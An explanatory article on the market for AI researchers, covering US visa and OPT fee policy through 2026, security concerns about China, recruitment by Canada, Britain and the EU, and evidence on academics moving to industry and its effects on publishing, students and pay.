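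Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, told officials to speed up visas for AI specialists, clarify the rules for people of extraordinary ability and consider adding AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations for which employers can skip part of the green card process. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then the State Department had tried out visa renewals inside the United States and let the trial lapse, and the Department of Homeland Security had finished updating the H-1B rules, which the revocation did not undo. Schedule A never changed, and the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) points out that it still lists no science or engineering jobs.

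The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, also wants the Pentagon to recruit researchers from Chinese AI laboratories. It calls the idea Project Paperclip 2.0, after the programme that brought German rocket scientists to America.

In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for new H-1B workers. A month later officials explained that the payment applied only to people outside the United States, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. A company could still hire a Chinese student from Stanford without paying, but would have to pay to hire a researcher living in Paris or Beijing. The rule therefore exempted the main route into the country for AI researchers, which is study at an American university, and penalised direct recruitment from abroad.

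Courts have disagreed about whether the payment is legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, and one in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. In July an appeals court refused to put the Massachusetts ruling on hold. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the court did not decide the appeal itself. Trump renewed the payment for a year in September, and a judge in California blocked it again on September 30. DHS has suspended the payment while the litigation continues.

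### The rules in late 2026

Other changes could matter more to AI researchers. Since September 15, 2026, new foreign students have needed an extension to stay longer than four years, and graduate students can't transfer to another programme. Milliken (2026), in *DHS ends duration of status for international students and researchers*, expects the extra applications to slow the system down. American computer science doctorates usually take five years or more, so most students will have to apply for an extension before they finish, and most will need one for OPT too. A student whose supervisor leaves for a company or another university can no longer simply follow or start again elsewhere.

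DHS has also proposed two large fees, neither of which was in force by late November. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap. Unlike the suspended payment, this fee would cover foreign graduates already in the country. Universities would avoid it for most hires because they are outside the cap. A company that pays a researcher a million dollars a year could easily afford the fee, but a start-up with six employees might hire someone else. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, reports that DHS has weighted the new lottery towards better-paid jobs, which should also favour the big AI companies.

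Under DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), universities would pay $70,000 for each student who starts OPT and $30,000 for each later period. DHS says the fees would reduce fraud and protect American workers. Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) replies that the "highly suspect employers" DHS has identified account for about 3% of participants, and that DHS could exclude those employers instead. The think tank also reports that 67% of foreign PhD graduates use OPT, and it expects participation to fall by 23% to 99%, a range too wide to show much beyond the direction of the effect. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (2026), Shen argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the law lets DHS recover only what the service costs.

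DHS expects universities to pay for "only" their "most promising students". A department might well pay for an outstanding student, but a doctoral student's promise is often unclear at 27, and the university would be paying for her to work for another employer.

Some students are already staying away. *Policy actions against international students* (2026), from the AAU, an association of leading American research universities, cites federal data showing that new international enrolment fell 17% in 2025–26 and graduate enrolment fell 12%. Stay rates will not reflect this for years, and even then they will exclude students who never came.

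### Security and jobs

Supporters of restriction worry most about technology reaching China. Their best recent example is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. High stay rates don't address cases like this, because Ding was living in California at the time. They do weaken the argument that America is training scientists for China. Corrigan and colleagues called fears of a "reverse brain drain" largely unfounded, though Corrigan told Axios (2022) that research security was still a concern.

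The other argument is about American workers. In the H-1B proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump accuses outsourcing companies of using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper staff. He cites a 2017 estimate that, without immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001 and had 6.1% to 10.8% more jobs. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, who produced that estimate, also found that immigration made Americans better off overall by increasing the output of information technology and lowering its price. Their evidence supports the claim that some workers lost out, but it comes from the 1990s programming boom and is a poor guide to a market in which companies compete for a few thousand AI researchers.

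The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, is the best test of a broad security policy. It became known for cases against professors accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding, and several of those cases collapsed. The department ended the initiative in February 2022 after accusations of racial profiling.

Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and it rose faster after the Initiative began. They also surveyed about 1,300 such scientists at American universities in the winter of 2021–22, and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. The rise in departures can't all be due to prosecutors, since there were also more Chinese scientists in America who could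 leave, Chinese universities had more money, and the pandemic caused disruption.

Robert Flynn, Glennon and co-authors dealt with some of these problems by comparing students with Chinese names to other students over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, students of Chinese origin became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, but those who did attend became only 4% less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Tension between the two governments apparently deterred newcomers much more than it drove out people already there. This fits Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that most Chinese AI researchers in America stayed.

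The share of new Chinese PhDs who planned to stay in the United States also recovered. It fell from 80.1% in 2020 to 73.8% in 2021 but was back up to 79.3% in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. This suggests that in a broad crackdown the United States mainly loses people before it can train them. Tighter controls inside companies would have done more than such a crackdown to stop Ding.

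### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada has tried hardest to benefit from American restrictions. Since 2017 it has promised many technology workers a work permit within about two weeks. In July 2023 it offered 10,000 permits to holders of American H-1B visas and received enough applications within two days to fill them all. It also committed C$125 million to a national AI strategy in 2017 and about C$444 million more in 2021. Part of the money pays for research chairs, of which there were 80 by the end of 2019. In late 2025 the government announced a further C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers in all fields.

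Britain's Global Talent visa, introduced in 2020, requires no job offer and has no cap, but it is expensive. In 2025 a five-year visa cost one person almost £6,000 upfront, mostly for access to the health service, and cost a family several times that. The same year the government set up a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers across all fields. Some American companies were reportedly offering a single AI researcher more than the whole fund.

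The European Union's main permit for skilled workers from outside the bloc is the Blue Card, which requires a job offer that pays above a minimum salary. Member states issued about 89,000 in 2023, and Germany issued more than three-quarters of them. In May 2025 the European Commission added €500 million over three years to attract scientists, under the name Choose Europe. European Research Council grant winners who move from outside the EU can also now request up to €2 million in extra money, double the previous limit.

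Visa and grant totals don't show how many AI researchers came, or how many would have come anyway. The broader counts are not encouraging, since Canada had a net loss in 2025 and Europe has gained only slightly since 2022.

There is better evidence that people go elsewhere when the United States turns them away. Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo found that many more skilled migrants applied to Canada after American officials began refusing more H-1B petitions in 2017. Their study covers skilled migrants in general, most of whom do not work in AI.

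## What happens when companies hire AI researchers away from universities?

When a professor joins a company, even one across town, her university loses a teacher, and other scientists may no longer see her work. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) measured this form of brain drain by looking for researchers whose papers switched from a university address to a company's, much as Shvadron and colleagues later traced scientists who left the United States. The method misses anyone who stops publishing after the move.

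One study used survival analysis, a method developed to study how long patients live, to estimate how likely a university researcher was to join a company in the following year, given her field and record. Researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, were much more likely to leave than others, and so were those with more influential papers. Researchers with close ties to other researchers were slightly less likely to leave.

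The team also compared the citations of researchers who moved to industry, before and after the move, with those of researchers who stayed in universities. The movers' work rose in the citation rankings at first, then slowly fell back as they spent longer in industry.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, revisited the question with a larger database and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, finding that researchers' work tended to be less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Young, highly cited researchers from leading universities were the most likely to leave. According to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, the 2025 study's model estimates that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers have 100 times the risk of leaving of those with average citations ten years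 in. Because few researchers in the second group leave in any one year, the ratio doesn't mean that most in the first group do.

### Does the move change the research?

If researchers' papers are weaker after they join a company, the company may have steered them towards safer, more commercial work, or it may be keeping their best work secret. A study of papers can't separate these two explanations. And if companies hire people just after a big success, their next few papers would probably be disappointing wherever they worked.

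There is good evidence that having a paper accepted at a major AI conference makes researchers more likely to join a big technology firm. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes its reviews, even for rejected papers, so they could compare people whose papers were accepted with people whose papers had similar scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

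Researchers who stop publishing disappear from publication records, so Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked papers to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. They compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. This is fairer than comparing those who left with people who never moved, because both groups were willing to change jobs.

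Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all. Their patents rose by 530%, which shows that they were still inventing. That increase started from a low base, since the share of them who patented anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

Miserocchi and her co-authors similarly compared people who joined the six big firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, publications by those who joined the firms had fallen by 57% relative to the tenure-track group, with a smaller drop in AI (46%) than in the rest of computer science (65%). Those who joined the firms were also 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited, but they became more likely to write an AI paper in the top 10% by citations.

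That seems to contradict the 2025 Jurowetzki paper, but average influence can fall while the number of hits rises. The rise in hits could come from companies keeping most of their work private and publishing the most impressive part, or from companies giving good researchers more computing power. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found a similar division between whole teams. Industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models, while university teams did more novel work. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, also found that company papers had more impact, but left open how much of this came from hiring successful academics.

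There is strong evidence that moving from a university to a company leads AI researchers to publish less, but weaker evidence that it makes them less original, because nobody outside the companies can read their unpublished work.

### Pay and computing power

The Census records also show what people earn, which earlier studies could only estimate. In 2001, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of pay in industry made $595,000, compared with $301,000 at the same percentile in academia. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000 (all in 2015 dollars). The gap had grown fivefold, to about $1.5 million a year, and is probably larger still because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

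Three years after leaving universities for companies, AI researchers earned on average 63% more than academics who had changed universities. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

Between 2001 and 2019, the share of AI researchers who worked in industry rose from 48% to 68%. The share of academics leaving for industry each year also grew, from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, all the growth in moves by these younger academics was to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over 20 years in business. About 70% of the people who left were still in industry five years later. These records end before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover the most intense years of hiring.

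Companies also have the computers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, as beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution* reports. Companies were nearly as dominant among notable models of all sizes in the AI Index's count for 2025. The three researchers also found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

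The difference in spending has since become enormous. According to Schneier and Sanders, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. By October, their plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune. Researchers who want to study how the largest models behave during training have few options outside the companies that train them.

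New graduates may nonetheless be moving back toward academia. In 2022, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and 20% into academia, according to Stanford's AI Index. The number of new PhDs then rose by 22% in two years, and a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the new PhDs took academic jobs instead of industry ones. Technology companies were hiring less in those years, so this may reflect the jobs available more than graduates' preferences. Some of the academic jobs were presumably temporary postdocs, whose holders could still leave academia.

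Companies have also begun recruiting from other departments. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a newspaper report reprinted in July 2026, describes the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI. Among economists, Alexander Imas joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic. All four are on leave, so they may return to their universities.

### How companies bid against each other

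Since 2025, the highest offers have mostly gone to people who had already left university. Mark Zuckerberg was unhappy with Meta's AI models that year and began hiring from rivals to build a new laboratory. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of a doctorate at the University of Washington and co-founded a start-up, reportedly got an offer of $250 million over four years. That is more than a hundred times what a professor at the 99th percentile earns. Even with such pay on offer, several of the new laboratory's recruits left within months.

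Companies can also hire a whole team at once through an acquihire, in which they recruit a start-up's key staff and license its technology without buying the firm. This is faster than a takeover and less likely to need approval from competition authorities. In 2024, however, Britain's regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at the start-up Inflection counted as a merger, though it cleared the deal.

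Windsurf, a California start-up that made a programming tool, shows how the money can be divided. OpenAI had planned to buy it for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google immediately agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired around 40 people, including the chief executive, his co-founder and some of the research staff. TechCrunch reported that about half the money went to Windsurf's investors, who got back nearly five times the roughly $243 million they had put in. The other half paid for the recruits' compensation, an average of about $30 million each, though the two founders got a large part of it.

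About 250 employees stayed with the company, which still had its product, its customers and more than $100 million in cash but had lost its leaders. Many of these employees had expected to make money from the sale to OpenAI and got nothing from Google. Three days later Cognition, another maker of AI programming tools, bought the rest of the company, reportedly for about $250 million, and promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds. Within weeks it laid off 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

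The deals have since become larger. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq, and hired its founder.

Companies may also hire researchers to keep them away from competitors. *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, discusses a paper in which Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large firms sometimes keep leading researchers "on the bench" for this reason. The think tank is sceptical, and cites the economist Ronald Coase's joke that his colleagues look for a monopoly whenever they don't understand a business practice. The fall in publications after a move doesn't show whether researchers are being kept idle, because those who stop publishing may be working on their employer's next model. The rise in patents suggests that most are not idle.

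### What students lose

If professors pass on knowledge that students can't get elsewhere, their departure should affect what the students do later. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tested this by looking at students' start-ups. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who left wholly or partly for business between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. The number leaving rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. By then, those leaving accounted for almost 19% of citations to AI professors at the universities they left.

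The two economists then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. They measured the share of each university's AI professors who had left in the six years before a class graduated. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures by tenured professors was associated with about 5% fewer AI founders. In an average-sized department, with seven AI professors, that increase is roughly one extra departure in six years.

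A declining city or a badly run university might lose both professors and entrepreneurs, so Gofman and Jin had to rule out these explanations. They compared each university with itself over time and allowed for national trends. They also found no effect from professors' departures on 1,531 graduates who had founded other kinds of information technology start-ups, though a general decline at the university should have hurt them too. The local economy was also an unlikely cause, because 87% of the AI founders had set up in a different city.

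Departures four to six years before students graduated, before most of them had enrolled, did the most harm. If professors had been taking their best students with them, later departures should have done more harm. The universities also kept attracting as many PhD students with prestigious fellowships as before, which suggests that the quality of new students had not dropped. The remaining explanation is that students learned less about AI.

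This is careful work, but its numbers are small, and the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The average university in the sample produced only 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% drop means about one fewer founder per university every thirty years. The funding estimates are harder to believe. They imply that if a university with 20 AI professors lost one tenured professor four to six years before a class graduated, start-ups founded by that class would raise about 27% less in their early rounds. That seems a lot for one person's departure, and only 276 of the AI start-ups had usable funding data.

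### Is society better off?

One argument in favour of this hiring is that companies can quickly turn an idea into a product that millions of people use. They also have the data and chips to try ideas that a university can't afford to test. Companies have published some of the most important work in the field, including Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

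High pay can also encourage more people to train, much as the chance of an American job filled nursing schools in the Philippines. Many of these people will end up in universities, hospitals or government. But universities can train them only if they have enough professors, and companies are hiring those professors away. Ahmed made the same point to MIT Sloan, and added that university researchers increasingly work towards benchmarks industry has chosen.

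The harm that economists can measure best is the loss of open research. Miserocchi and her co-authors estimate that about 1,050 more AI papers would appear each year if the researchers who joined the six big firms had taken academic jobs. That is about three-quarters of the number NeurIPS accepted in 2019, but the conference has since quadrupled in size, and the field now has plenty of papers. The estimate could also be too high if researchers publish unusually fast just before they move, hoping to get hired.

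The loss of independent critics may matter more. Publications on security and robotics, fields in which outsiders check whether products are safe, also fall sharply when researchers join big firms. A company's own staff can look for flaws, and often know far more about the system than any professor, but their employer decides whether the public hears about them. Outside researchers can publish what they like, but they often can't do the tests without access to the model and its training data.

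Universities still publish most AI research, according to *Structural Shifts in Institutional Participation and Collaboration*, a study of papers posted online before peer review. It also finds that academics and company researchers work together much less than they would if they chose co-authors at random, even though Liang and colleagues found that mixed teams produce the most influential work.

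### What universities and governments could do

Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public computing power may matter as much as ordinary research subsidies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 AI chips and cost £225 million. The four big American companies spend that much about every four hours. Machines of this size can't train a rival to the best commercial models, but they are big enough for many experiments on smaller ones. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre have built Apertus, a language model that is public along with its data and training process. Outsiders can therefore study how it came to behave as it does, which they can't do with a commercial model.

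Some professors take joint appointments, working for a company while keeping a university post. Yann LeCun kept his chair at New York University during his twelve years at Meta, which he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) reports that students' start-ups suffered more when professors left partly than when they left completely. A professor with two jobs has less time for students, and the university can't give her post to anyone else while she holds it. Professors who keep a university post also tend to be the most prominent, so their absence may matter more to begin with. A joint appointment would probably do less harm if the company paid enough of the salary for the university to hire a second person.

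Gofman also found no measurable effect on start-ups when a university replaced a departing professor with someone of similar standing. Quick replacement is therefore the best-supported remedy for a single university. It helps universities as a whole less, because the replacement usually comes from another university.

Schneier and Sanders advise universities not to compete on pay for top researchers, but to spend the money on graduate students and postdocs and offer established researchers freedom. They cite evidence that industry jobs that allow publication pay about 20% less than similar jobs that don't, so researchers apparently value being able to publish. If an industry job pays 63% more, the university job pays 39% less, and the freedom to publish would make up for about half of that gap. Tenure and the pleasure of choosing one's own problems might make up for the rest. At the 99th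 percentile, the university pays 80% less, and these benefits will attract only people who don't care much about money.

### Will researchers stay scarce?

Companies that compete for these researchers assume that a few people make a large difference to how fast a company progresses. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even if the true August share were half as high, the increase over six months would be important.

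AI doesn't yet make researchers unnecessary. If Claude did 26% of the work without help, the same staff could get through at most 35% more, because they would still have to do the other 74% themselves. While researchers are still needed, those who decide which experiments to run may become more valuable, since each of them can direct more work. On that view, the pay offers of 2025 make sense, because a company about to spend billions on computing has good reason to pay a great deal for someone who can stop it wasting 5% of the money.

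Junior researchers are more exposed to automation. Schneier and Sanders write that technology companies are already betting on AI to replace many entry-level engineers. Doctoral students learn partly by doing routine work that AI now does well, such as writing code and running variations on an experiment, so universities may have to find other ways to teach judgement. If AI eventually becomes better than people at choosing experiments too, hiring a famous researcher will give a company much less advantage. Universities could then use the same AI models as everyone else, but they would still need money for computers to run the experiments.
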